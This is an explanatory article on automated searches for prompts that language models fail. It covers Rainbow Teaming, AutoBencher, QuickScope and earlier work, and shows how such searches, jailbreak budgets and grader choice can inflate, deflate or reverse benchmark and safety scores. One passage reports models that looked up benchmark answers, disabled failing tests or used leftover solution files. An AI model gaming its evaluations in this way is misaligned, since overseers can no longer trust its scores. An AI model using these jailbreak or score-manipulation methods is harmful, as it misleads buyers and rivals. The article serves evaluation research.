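# Automated search for prompts that language models fail, and its use in gaming benchmarks

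## How a benchmark score is made and how a search for prompts can change it

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. A program can search for questions that a particular model gets wrong, much faster than a person could write them. The people running the search can use the results to repair the model or build a harder test. They can also use them to lower a rival's score, or search instead for prompts that raise their own, without changing either model's ability. Raising a score or a rank in this way is called benchmark gaming.

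The smallest part of a benchmark is the item: one question or task, together with the rule for marking it. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used exam, has multiple-choice items from 57 subjects, each with four options. An evaluator wraps the item in a prompt format, i.e. the instructions and layout around the question, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a grader. The grader may be an answer key, a program, a person or another language model. The average of the marks is the score, and sorting the models by score gives the ranking. (Some rankings rest on ratings instead, skill numbers that a formula infers from wins and losses between pairs of models.)

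*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, treats all these choices as part of the test. They can affect a score a good deal. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) let each model generate only one token (a word or piece of a word) and took the first valid letter in it as the answer. A model that began with "The correct option is" would have received no credit, whichever letter it would have given next.

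### Accuracy and its standard error

Give item i the mark sᵢ = 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy on n items is then

p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different p. The standard error estimates how large that difference typically is:

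SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Dubrovsky and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.74 for Qwen2-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, on 285 MMLU items. The standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 285), or about 0.026. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy, from about 0.69 to 0.79.

Another open model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.69 on the same items, 0.05 (about 14 items) behind Qwen2-7B. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.038, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models item by item is more precise, because models tend to fail the same items. Miller's formula for the standard error in this paired case is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. If r were 0.5, the standard error would fall to 0.027 and the gap would be almost 1.9 standard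 errors, still a little short of the usual threshold for significance. A leaderboard would still put Qwen2-7B first. Miller observes that the industry puts the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is significant.

Even these margins are probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and 285 is close to that limit. The uncertainty is greater still when items resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 maths problems drawn from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. A search that works by varying its own earlier successes also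 produces groups of similar items.

The standard error also assumes that the test items were drawn at random, and no correction to the formula can fix a violation of that assumption. If someone picked the 285 items after seeing which ones a model fails, the formula still returns 0.03 or less. A longer test does not help, because it shrinks the standard error but not necessarily the bias. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Benchmark gaming raises benchmark accuracy without changing generalized accuracy.

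### The search loop

Automated searches for failures differ a great deal in their details, but they share one cycle:

1. A generator, which may be a simple program or a language model, proposes a prompt.
2. The target model, the one whose failures the search looks for, answers it.
3. A grader marks the answer.
4. The program keeps or discards the prompt, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

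The program repeats the cycle until it has used up its search budget, which is the number of prompts or attempts it may try. A prompt that the program keeps because the target model fails on it is an adversarial prompt. If the rule in step 4 is reversed, so that the program keeps the prompts the model gets right, the same search raises the score.

The usual summary of a search is its attack success rate, the share of prompts or goals for which it produced the intended failure. This rate means little without the number of attempts the search was allowed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, shows how the two are related. If one attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p₀, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. For p₀ = 0.01, the same model has an attack success rate of 1% with one attempt per prompt and about 98%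 with 392.

Grader errors also distort the rate. If α is the true failure rate, the chapter gives the expected measured rate as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If a model truly fails on 2% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of failures but flags 5% of acceptable answers, the measured rate is 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the measured failures are the grader's mistakes. Step 4 can then make the error worse, because the search generates new prompts from those the grader flagged and can drift towards prompts that the grader misjudges as easily as towards prompts that the model fails.

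### Two early searches

The method is older than today's chatbots. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applied it to SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by selecting part of the text. The main procedure, AddSent, replaced some of the question's words with antonyms or similar names, then combined the altered question with a fake answer to form a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. The program then tried each remaining sentence at the end of the paragraph and kept the one that produced the system's worst answer. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII (John Elway). After AddSent added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen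 systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75% to 36%.

The failures were mostly real. Jia and Liang inspected 100 by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question. Human scores fell by 13.1 points on AddSent, but by only 3.4 when each paragraph received one sentence chosen at random. Much of the larger drop came from taking the worst result from up to five versions, which gave people more chances to make an ordinary mistake. Retraining did not fix the weakness. One system trained on such sentences improved from 35% to 70%, but apparently by learning patterns in the search's sentences, since it scored 39% once the researchers used different fake answers and moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph.

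In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the generator. The target was a chatbot that DeepMind had built on its Gopher model, the generator was also Gopher, and a smaller model graded replies as offensive or not. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. One method of feeding these failures back to the generator put earlier questions into its prompt as examples. Each question was weighted by e^(10r), where r is the grader's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0. Another method trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with offensive replies as the reward. This raised the rate above 40%, but the generator mostly repeated one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible",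 as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The systems in both experiments are now outdated, and their failure rates don't show how often current models fail, but the process of generating prompts, grading the replies and feeding the failures back is still in use.

### What the search can see

How well a search works depends partly on what it can read from the target model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe black-box access as sending queries and observing outputs, and white-box access as reaching the inner workings, such as the weights (the numbers that training has set) and the gradients (how the output would shift if one of those numbers changed). Usage of the two terms varies for levels of access in between. NIST (2025), in its glossary of attacks, counts a search as black-box even if the model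 returns confidence scores with its answers. Dubrovsky and colleagues call their search white-box because they ran the models on their own machines and read the probability of each option, A to D. For a search on a multiple-choice test, what matters is whether it can read these probabilities or only the chosen letter.

The reason is simple. Suppose a rewording lowers the model's probability of the correct option from 0.9 to 0.6. The letter stays the same, so a black-box search learns nothing from the attempt. A white-box search registers progress and builds on it. Jia and Liang ran versions of their search with different access on the same four systems:

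| Search | What it reads from the model | What it may add | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.7% |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | One approved sentence, at random | 43% |
| AddSent | Answers | The most damaging approved sentence | 31.3% |
| AddAny | Answer probabilities | Any ten words, including the question's own | 6.7% |
| AddCommon | Answer probabilities | Any ten common words | 46.1% |

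AddAny started from ten random words and replaced them one at a time, each time keeping the word that most lowered the expected score. The score fell to 6.7%. AddCommon had the same access to the model but lowered the score less than a random sentence did, so the words a search is allowed to use matter at least as much as its access to the model.

Failures found by white-box search also transferred poorly to other systems. When AddAny fitted word strings to one system, that system scored 2.7% on them, while two systems of another design still scored around 50%. AddSent's sentences hurt all four systems about equally. An evaluator looking for general weaknesses would therefore prefer AddSent, while a competitor who wants to lower only one rival's score would prefer AddAny.

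### Where search acts on a score, and who runs it

Deployers, developers and third-party evaluators all run automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* addresses its draft advice to all three. They can use prompt searches at several stages of producing a score.

The first step in making a benchmark score is choosing the items. An evaluator who wants a test that strong models have not yet mastered may reasonably keep only the items that some current model fails. If that model is then included in the ranking, this selection effect lowers its score even though the model has not changed. In tournaments where models write questions for each other, the rules can reward a model for writing self-favouring questions, which it answers correctly and the other models miss.

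Search can also change the wording of the items, or the instructions around them, while keeping the same items. Evaluators do this openly because a clumsy prompt can hide what a model is able to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to tune prompts on one set of items, typically 70–80% of the total, and to report the score on the rest. It ranks tuning on the reported items among the most common and most consequential mistakes. A developer who does this, by accident or on purpose, gets a better score than the model deserves. A competitor would look for wordings that keep an item's meaning but make a rival's model fail.

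At a later stage, the search can target the answer that reaches the grader, even if the items and their wording are fixed. The Network's guide mentions models that looked up benchmark answers online, disabled failing tests, or found solution files left in the testing environment. In these cases the model under test may itself do the searching, and its developer gets credit for the score. At the final stage, publication, a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

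Perez and colleagues compared outside attackers with a company's own testers. An attacker needs only one success, while the testers have to guard against every possible attack. But the testers can send as many queries as their computers allow, inspect the weights and training data, and start before release. A competitor who wants to reorder a leaderboard needs more than one success, though perhaps not many more, since losing fifteen items would have put Qwen2-7B behind Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone can download Qwen2-7B, so that competitor could run it privately, read its probabilities and query it without limit. The developer would then have little advantage beyond the training data and a head start.

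## Rainbow Teaming: evolving a varied set of prompts that a model fails

Rainbow Teaming searches for many different prompts that a target model fails. Earlier searches tended to return many versions of the same prompt. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the method mainly to safety, looking for prompts that draw harmful answers from chatbots, and also to trivia questions. The search uses only the target model's answers, not its probabilities.

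### Why a search for success alone repeats itself

Suppose a generator uses two tricks, one that succeeds on 10% of attempts and one that succeeds on 5%, and the program writes each new round of prompts by varying the last round's successes. If the tricks start out equally common, the better one is twice as common after one round and about a thousand times as common after ten. The weaker trick still works 5% of the time, but the search almost never tries it. Something like this happened to Perez and colleagues, whose trained generator put the word "invisible" into most of its questions. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off between variety and success in later work: simply asking a language model for attacks gives varied prompts that seldom succeed, while reinforcement learning gives nearly identical prompts that often succeed.

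How much repetition among the prompts matters depends on who runs the search. A developer who trains a model on a thousand versions of one trick has fixed only one weakness, and a test-maker with a thousand variants of one question has far fewer than a thousand independent items. But a competitor who just wants a rival to score badly may be satisfied with a single trick that works everywhere.

### The grid and the cycle

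Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. It sorts prompts into a grid whose dimensions are features such as topic or length, and each cell holds one prompt. A new prompt competes only with the prompt already in its cell, so if the two tricks above belonged to different cells, the better one could never displace the other. This method, called quality-diversity search, looks for the best solution in every cell instead of the best overall. It also has harmless uses. For example, *DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to evolve a varied set of hard but solvable questions for training a language model.

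One iteration of Rainbow Teaming runs as follows:

1. The program draws a parent prompt at random from the grid and separately chooses the cell that the new prompt should fill.
2. A generator (in the safety runs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2) rewrites the parent once for each feature, so that the result fits the chosen cell.
3. The program measures how many word sequences the new prompt shares with its parent, using BLEU, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. It discards the new prompt if the score is 0.6 or more.
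4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A grader, again Llama 2 70B, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

The search is more likely to choose cells where it has done badly so far. Each cell has a fitness F between 0 and 1, which estimates how well its prompt works, and the probability of choosing the cell is proportional to e^(−F/0.1). (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign, and the formula would then favour cells whose prompts already work, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) The parent prompt can come from any cell in the grid, so a prompt that succeeds in one cell can be used to create prompts for others.

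Each prompt's cell is fixed in advance, and no classifier checks afterwards that the prompt belongs there. Since the categories also overlap, one strong prompt could fill many cells almost unchanged. The grid alone doesn't prevent this repetition, so the method also uses a BLEU filter. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, the attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts in the grid repeat each other's wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

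The grader compares two answers because a fixed score is easier to exploit. One variant instead kept the prompt whose answer was more likely to be unsafe according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The resulting prompts did better when Llama Guard counted the successes and worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search had fitted to Llama Guard's mistakes. The search also had almost nothing left to improve once the scores reached their maximum of 1.

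### One question through the cycle

For trivia, the grid had 400 cells, combining ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length ranges between 24 and 96 characters. The target model was Llama 2-chat 7B, and the search started from 256 questions in TriviaQA, a public trivia set. One question it found was "What was the name of the ship in the novel 'Moby-Dick'?" At 55 characters, it would belong in the cell for arts-and-entertainment questions that begin with "what" and have 52 to 60 characters. The paper doesn't give the question's parent, so the parent and the intermediate versions here are invented.

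Suppose the program draws "Where was the ship Titanic built?" from a history cell. The generator changes the topic ("Where did the ship in 'Moby-Dick' set sail?"), then changes the question word ("What was the ship in 'Moby-Dick' called?"), and then lengthens the question to its published form. The final question shares hardly any word sequences with the original, so it passes the filter. Llama 2-chat 7B, told to answer in one or two words, answered "USS Enterprise".

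The last step differs from the safety version because it is hard to judge which of two unrelated trivia questions drew the more wrong answer. A larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, correctly answered the same question with "Pequod". The grader, also a language model, read the question and both answers and decided whether the question was factual and objective, and whether the larger model's answer was better. The Moby-Dick question met both conditions and entered the grid with a fitness of 1. If it had failed either one, the program would have kept it only if the cell was empty, with a fitness of 0.1, as material for later rewriting. By the formula above, the program is e⁹ (about 8,000) times as likely to work next on a cell with such a placeholder as on a cell with a success.

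After 1,000 iterations, the search had filled 97% of the cells, with a mean fitness of 0.91. A baseline that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, with a mean of 0.79, and left gaps, especially among the short questions. If the means cover only filled cells, about 90% of the search's filled cells contained a successful question, compared with 77% of the baseline's.

The grader had no answer key, so a success means only that it judged the larger model's answer to be better than the smaller one's. The Moby-Dick failure is clearly real. Another success is more doubtful. The prompt asked where someone first proposed a famous equation for the gravitational pull of a celestial body. The smaller model answered "Galileo", which is not a place, but the larger model's answer, "Cambridge", is right only if such a vague question has a single right answer.

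The procedure also looks for questions that one chosen model answers better than another. A developer could put its own model in the larger model's place and make a rival's model the target. The search would then produce hundreds of varied trivia questions that favour the developer's model.

### Results on models of 2023 and 2024

The safety grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the grid's prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small open models from that time, so the rates don't show how current models would do. Two baselines did worse against Llama 2-chat 7B. One generated every prompt from scratch, and the other evolved each cell's prompt only from that cell's own prompt, so borrowing from other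 cells evidently helped.

People mostly agreed that the failures were real. Four of the paper's authors read 100 answers drawn from several versions of the experiment and judged 70% of them unsafe. GPT-4 classified 66% of the same answers as unsafe, and Llama Guard classified 77% as unsafe. The four authors agreed with each other 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the two automatic graders.

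To find out whether the failures belonged to one model, Samvelyan and colleagues tried each set of prompts on the other models, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Here a prompt succeeded if Llama Guard flagged any of four answers:

| Model the search attacked | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
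| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the prompts were half as successful on other models as on the one the search had attacked. This varied widely, and prompts from the two Llama searches transferred to Mistral and Vicuna much better than the reverse. But on every set of prompts, the model that the search had attacked failed most often, or tied for most often. Llama 2 was the safest of the five models on three of the sets and the least safe on the set found by attacking it. A safety ranking based on any one of these sets would therefore penalise the model that was attacked to produce it, even if every failure was real.

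Training a model on these prompts made it more resistant to attack, but less so than a test on similar prompts suggested. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, had the 70B model write refusals for the 1,200 prompts in twelve of them, and trained the 7B model on those prompts and refusals. On the 300 prompts in the other three grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly, from 41.2% to 40.5%. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, the attack success rate rose to 39%. The 300 test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the model had been trained on prompts like them, whereas a new search could adapt to the trained model. A developer who published only the 0.3% would therefore make the model look much safer than it was.

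### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

The search generates several hundred prompts for each one in the final safety grid. The paper gives batch sizes of both 16 and 32 prompts per iteration, so 2,000 iterations produce 32,000 or 64,000 new prompts for 100 cells. This makes the 92% success rate hard to compare with a rate from single attempts. For example, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

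The search's success also depends on its freedom to choose what to ask for. Samvelyan and colleagues ran it on 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard set, with ten prompts for each. It succeeded on 41 of the 100 according to Llama Guard, but on only 7 according to JailbreakBench's own classifier.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only under two conditions: the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the grading must measure those quantities validly. They found that the first condition was not met in a study that reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings) and picked the most promising, while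 GCG had one answer per request.

They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2-chat 7B, 50 times each, with no attack and with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts each, had reported 88% for the best of them on that model. The graders differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%. Some of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

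Putting the average rate into the formula is not enough to correct for the search budget, because requests can differ in their chance of success. The 87% assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. If the model always fails on two requests in a hundred and never on the rest, the rate is 2% whether there is one attempt or a hundred. In an experiment with 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that making the sampling more random left the one-attempt rate near 20% at all but the highest settings. It still raised the rate for the best of 49 attempts, because more requests had a small chance of success rather than almost none. A fair comparison needs either equal budgets or separate success rates for each request.

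The grader's errors can make two systems with the same true failure rate appear to differ. In an example from the same paper, two systems each fail on half of all requests. The grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers, so the expected measured failure rate is 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives an expected rate of 60%. The grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

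*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, varying both the grader and the budget. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the grader only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The change of grader moved it from first to last among the eight attacks. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers picked for review, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

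Another ranking reversed when the budget changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32%, when the first could draw up to 25 answers and the second only one. With at most five answers each, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. Its starting points were also cut from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and do not claim statistical significance.

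A large budget also magnifies the grader's errors, since every extra answer is another chance for a false alarm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Because the labels cover only flagged answers, they don't show how well graders handle ordinary refusals. Adding more graders doesn't always fix the errors, since on some requests four graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

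The choice of grader can reverse which of two models looks safer, which is useful to a company that wants to look safer than a rival. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and found attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to separate the models. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labeller had not counted as successes, of which 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The developer of either model could therefore have made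 the other look worse by choosing an established grader, without running any new prompts.

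## AutoBencher: letting a language model build the test

Unlike Rainbow Teaming, which searches for individual prompts, AutoBencher searches for whole topics that models know poorly. The program, from Stanford University, then writes a test on the best topic it finds. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) treat test-writing as an optimisation problem. They define a numerical measure for each quality that a good dataset should have, and a language model looks for topics that score higher on those measures.

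### Scoring a dataset

Let v be the list of accuracies that a group of models achieves on a dataset. Li and colleagues define four qualities:

- **Difficulty** = 1 − max(v), the error rate of the best model.
- **Separation** = the mean of |vₘ − mean(v)|, i.e. how far a typical model's accuracy is from the average.
- **Novelty** = 1 − rank correlation(v̂, v), where v̂ is the list of accuracies that one would predict from the models' scores on existing tests.
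- **Salience** = 1 if the topic is important enough and 0 if not. For factual subjects, the topic's Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views.

If three models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, difficulty is 0.1 and separation is 0.13. Novelty takes one more step. A linear regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new dataset from its old scores, and the program compares the predicted order of the models with the actual order. Novelty is 0 if the two orders are the same and about 1 if they are unrelated. The program then looks for the salient topic with the highest value of

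J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation

with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, because separation is usually a much smaller number than the other two.

A search that maximises novelty will pick up noise along with real surprises, because a dataset that ranked the models at random would also have a novelty score close to 1. The separation term helps only if the dataset is large enough that the gaps between the models' scores are unlikely to be due to chance.

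### The loop, and one subject through two rounds

In the main experiments the generator was GPT-4 Turbo, and the target model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B or Mistral 7B. One round runs as follows:

1. The generator proposes five topics within a subject such as history.
2. The program drops the topics that are not salient.
3. For each remaining topic, the generator reads relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers.
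4. The target model answers the questions without seeing the articles, and GPT-4 Turbo, now as grader, compares its answers with the key.
5. The program adds each topic and its accuracy to a list, which the generator reads before it proposes the next five.

After eight rounds, the program computes J for every topic, using 17 models instead of just the target. The generator then writes a larger dataset on the topic with the highest J. The search costs about $15.

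The articles let the generator write questions that it could not have answered itself. When Li and colleagues removed the articles for economics, the best models answered every question correctly and the median model scored 95%. For maths, the generator writes Python code that computes the answer. For other languages, it writes in English and then translates.

Li and colleagues illustrate the first round with three history topics: important events in the Second World War (accuracy 0.9), key figures in the industrial revolution (0.93) and the history of science (0.7). Their example stops there, so the second-round score here is invented. The generator receives the three results with an instruction to find topics with low accuracy, and moves away from famous events. Suppose it proposes secret societies, a topic the real search against Mixtral reached, and Mixtral gets 20 of the 50 questions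 right. "Secret society, 0.4" is then added to the generator's prompt for the third round. The prompt gets longer in this way each round, but the generator itself does not change.

This feedback raised the difficulty of the final history dataset from 0.26 to 0.44. For the full history result, J = 0.39 + 0.44 + 10 × 0.042 = 1.25, compared with 0.46 for the history subjects in MMLU.

### Gains over existing tests

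The table gives each quality for the existing human-written tests and then for AutoBencher's.

| Subject | Novelty | Separation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.103 → 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.056 → 0.321 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.400 → 0.475 |
| Other languages | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.606 → 0.113 |
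| Maths | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.386 → 0.514 |

Li and colleagues report that the new tests are 22% more difficult and lower the rank correlation by 27%, and that the improvements hold in every subject. But the two figures match the averages for history, economics and science only. The new questions were far easier than the old ones in other languages, and they separated the models less in maths.

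The best-known finding concerns Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro, usually sixth of the 17 models in economics, came 15th on this topic, behind small open models such as Mistral 7B. But the gap was small. All 17 published accuracies match multiples of 1/42 after rounding, so the models seem to have been ranked on about 42 questions, of which Gemini Pro answered 20 correctly and Mistral 7B 24.

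### Were the answers right, and were the gaps real?

Li and colleagues had crowdworkers check the answers in factual subjects against Wikipedia, and computer science PhD students check the maths. About 5% of the answers were wrong, ranging from 3% in maths to 7.2% in history. Human-written tests have a similar error rate, but errors matter more in a search for failures, because a model that gives the correct answer to those questions is marked wrong. The best model got 47% of the history questions wrong, so errors in the answer key could explain up to about 15% of its apparent failures.

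A question can also be bad even when its answer key is correct. One item asks what happened to ammonoids, an extinct group of shellfish, during the Permian–Triassic extinction, but the expected answer describes a wave of extinctions ten million years earlier. That answer can pass a check against the article even though it doesn't answer the question.

To test whether the weaknesses came from the topics or from how GPT-4 Turbo asked about them, Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write roughly 50 challenging questions on each of the same topics. The ranks below come from the published tables (the paper's text sometimes differs by one place).

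| Model and topic | Usual rank | On AutoBencher's questions | On people's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, Fordism | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenChat 3.5, Fordism | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro, secret societies | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, secret societies | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro, Permian extinction | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Claude 2.0, Permian extinction | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Gemini Pro's unexpected trouble with Fordism persisted, but the other five surprises shrank a great deal or vanished. Li and colleagues still conclude that their findings are robust, because people's questions on these topics were also more novel and, on average, more difficult than the existing tests. But novelty rises with noise, and the difficulty in economics fell from 0.32 to 0.13. The experiment doesn't prove that the five were accidents of the search, because the ranks are uncertain in both versions with so few questions,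 and crowdworkers may write easier questions. It does suggest that the generated questions alone are not enough evidence to claim that a rival's model has a "knowledge gap".

The model that generates the questions could also favour models from its own family. Li and colleagues found no sign of this between OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus came first on questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the GPT and Claude models ranked in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. A developer who wanted to make its own model look better could more easily replace J with the gap between that model and a competitor's, much as Rainbow Teaming's trivia search compared two models.

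### Describing a weakness in words

Knowing that a model fails on a topic such as Fordism doesn't explain why it fails. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, try to describe the cause. Their generator takes the target model's right and wrong answers on an existing test, along with its written reasoning, proposes a type of mistake the model may be making, and writes new questions to provoke it. The program keeps questions that the target gets wrong and a grader model accepts as correct, provided they differ enough from each other. A language model then groups these questions and describes each group in a phrase, which Brown and colleagues call a task.

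This produced hundreds of tasks for models released in 2024 and early 2025. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini tended to accept false claims when the prompt repeated them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstated the link between progress in quantum computing and progress towards artificial general intelligence. Reading the target's reasoning helped the generator write harder legal questions, but generally didn't help it write harder questions about common misconceptions. Weaker models usually also failed questions written against strong ones.

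The descriptions may not explain why the target failed. Those for legal questions include "uses passive voice for neutrality" and "uses precise legal definitions", which would fit almost any question about a contract. Since the program describes only the questions that the target failed, a phrase can be true of every failure without being related to the cause. Checking this would require writing new questions with and without the feature and comparing the error rates. Brown and colleagues call their datasets small and noisy compared with standard tests. A run uses about a million input tokens to produce about 50 successful questions.

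Their forecasting questions avoid the problem of the answer key altogether. The generator looks for pairs of events on which the target contradicts itself. If a is the probability the model gives to event A, b the probability of B if A happens, and c the probability of both, then ab should equal c. The size of the contradiction is

|ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c))

with a small constant added under the root. A model that answers 50%, 60% and 50% implies a 30% chance of both events while stating 50%. Its score is 0.32, just above the 0.30 that the search required. The contradiction is real whatever happens later, and nobody needs to know the future to confirm it. To reduce the effect of chance, Brown and colleagues asked the model for each forecast five times.

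### QuickScope's guarantee

The basic way to check whether a failure was bad luck is to ask the model again. This works best with a benchmark that can produce many versions of the same question. DyVal, for example, generates reasoning problems from settings such as the type of problem and the number of nested steps. Each of its 4,440 combinations of settings can produce any number of new questions, and the model's true error rate on a combination is the share of those questions it would get wrong in the long run.

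*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) searches for the combinations with the highest true error rates. Spreading its budget of 20,000 questions evenly would give each DyVal combination four or five. If the model failed 60% of the time on every combination, about 13% of them (more than 570) would still have a measured error rate of 100% after four questions, despite being no harder than the rest.

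QuickScope instead concentrates its questions on combinations that seem likely to be hard. For each combination, it keeps a confidence interval, with a lower and an upper bound on the true error rate. It gives half of each batch to the combination with the highest measured error rate and most of the rest to those whose upper bound is still high, because they could turn out to be harder. It also keeps adding new combinations, some at random and some that resemble earlier successes. Once a combination's lower bound reaches a threshold τ, QuickScope certifies it as hard and uses its remaining questions on other combinations.

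The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every lower bound is at or below the true error rate. Lundy and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and, for DyVal, τ to 0.9, so there is at most a 1% chance that the certified list contains any combination with a true error rate below 90%. Certifying even a single combination chosen in advance would take 44 failures in a row, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. The bounds have to be wider still because the program checks many combinations repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a lower bound to exceed the true error rate.

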